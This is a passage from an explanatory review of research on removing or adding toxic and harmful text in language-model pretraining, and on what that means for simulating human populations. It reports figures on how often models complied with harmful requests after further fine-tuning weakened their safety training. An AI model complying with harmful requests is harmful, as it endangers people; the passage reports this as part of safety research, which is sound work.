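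In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models generate less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. This happened with both C4 and the Pile, another large text collection. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites earlier evidence that such filtering marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities.

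In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye and colleagues labeled training text instead of deleting it, using either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. Only 4.14% of their samples scored above 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The share was less than 1% for Wikipedia but 11% and 18% for two collections of stories and books. Personal blogs also tell stories, so toxicity filters may remove more text from blogs than from encyclopedias.

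Deliberately adding toxic text can even make a model easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a different team from the one that studied invented personas, trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4. They kept the amount of C4 the same and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. This table shows the average toxicity of what the models wrote in one test, on a scale from 0 to 100:

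| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Models trained partly on 4chan text were more toxic at first than models trained without it, but less toxic after every kind of intervention. Li and colleagues found that the models trained on 4chan text had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which would make it easier to steer them away from toxic output. The advantage under steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

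*Safety Pretraining* has a similar result for harmful requests. Maini and colleagues rated web text for harm and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then trained each model further on maths problems, which can weaken earlier safety training. The model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The rate fell to about 8% when they also tagged harmful passages in the training text and steered the model away from writing anything likely to carry the tag.

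Some of the same researchers later tested when to add the rewritten harmful material and refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares adding them to safe text from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that received the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

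The evidence is mixed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found a benefit from deleting toxic sentences, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* concludes that harmful training data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes worsens it. Still, these experiments undermine the assumption that removing more harmful text always makes a model safer.

### Why this may not carry over to simulation

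General models and simulated populations serve different purposes. Suppose that 3% of a forum's real users write abuse. A model that never writes abuse would get a perfect score on a toxicity test but fail to reproduce those users. The moral lessons that made Maini and colleagues' models safer could make a simulated bully apologise too readily.

Li and colleagues name role-playing and simulating people as uses where excluding data could have unintended consequences, but they didn't test this. A model with a clearer representation of toxicity might be better at playing both a hostile user and a calm one. But they only steered their models towards less toxicity, so nobody knows whether steering towards more would produce realistic hostility or just more swearing.

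The harmful text is also different. A model may learn from 4chan posts how people insult each other, but it probably learns much less from them about how someone copes after an assault. The benefits for recognising and controlling toxicity are therefore weak evidence of similar benefits for portraying adversity.

Adding harmful text to the response model's training also wouldn't fix a persona pool that the harm filter had already changed, because the personas still wouldn't mention the missing experiences.

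Model size may also matter, since the models trained with 4chan text or on rewritten harmful text had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, while Hu and colleagues used response models with up to 72 billion. A more relevant experiment would be to train two versions of HumanLLM, one with and one without the high-quality posts that the harm filter removed, and compare their answers about hardship, conflict and mood with those of real people.

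### Comparing the remedies

The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has tested the remedies against each other in a social simulation:

| Remedy | Realism gained | Risk left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite graphic details and blur identifying ones | Potentially large for adversity, small for hostility | No consent; people who know the story may recognise it | Low |
| Delete sentences instead of whole posts | Small, because the worst experiences still disappear | Similar to the current filter | Low |
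| Keep posts with detailed labels | Potentially large for both adversity and social tension | No consent; stored harmful text; wrong labels | Low to moderate |
| Interview people with their consent | Large for adversity, small for hostility | Distress during interviews; people mentioned in the stories | High |
| Have base models write life stories | Moderate for social tension, uncertain for adversity | Little risk to real people; frequencies may be wrong | Moderate |
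| Train the response model on harmful text | Unknown, but probably larger for social tension | Abusive output | High |

Detailed labels and rewritten personas work well together because the labels let researchers keep victims' accounts while leaving out most abusive writing, and the rewriting limits what other people can learn from the personas. For a pool that a team has already built from public posts, this combination would probably recover the most adversity for the least money. The writers still wouldn't have consented, so a team that considers consent essential would have to choose between interviews and stories from base models.

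Instructing a model to add hostility is cheaper than collecting real hostile text by any method, and it may be enough for testing an abuse detector. A few hundred interviews are expensive, but they could be worth it when planning a service for victims of domestic violence.
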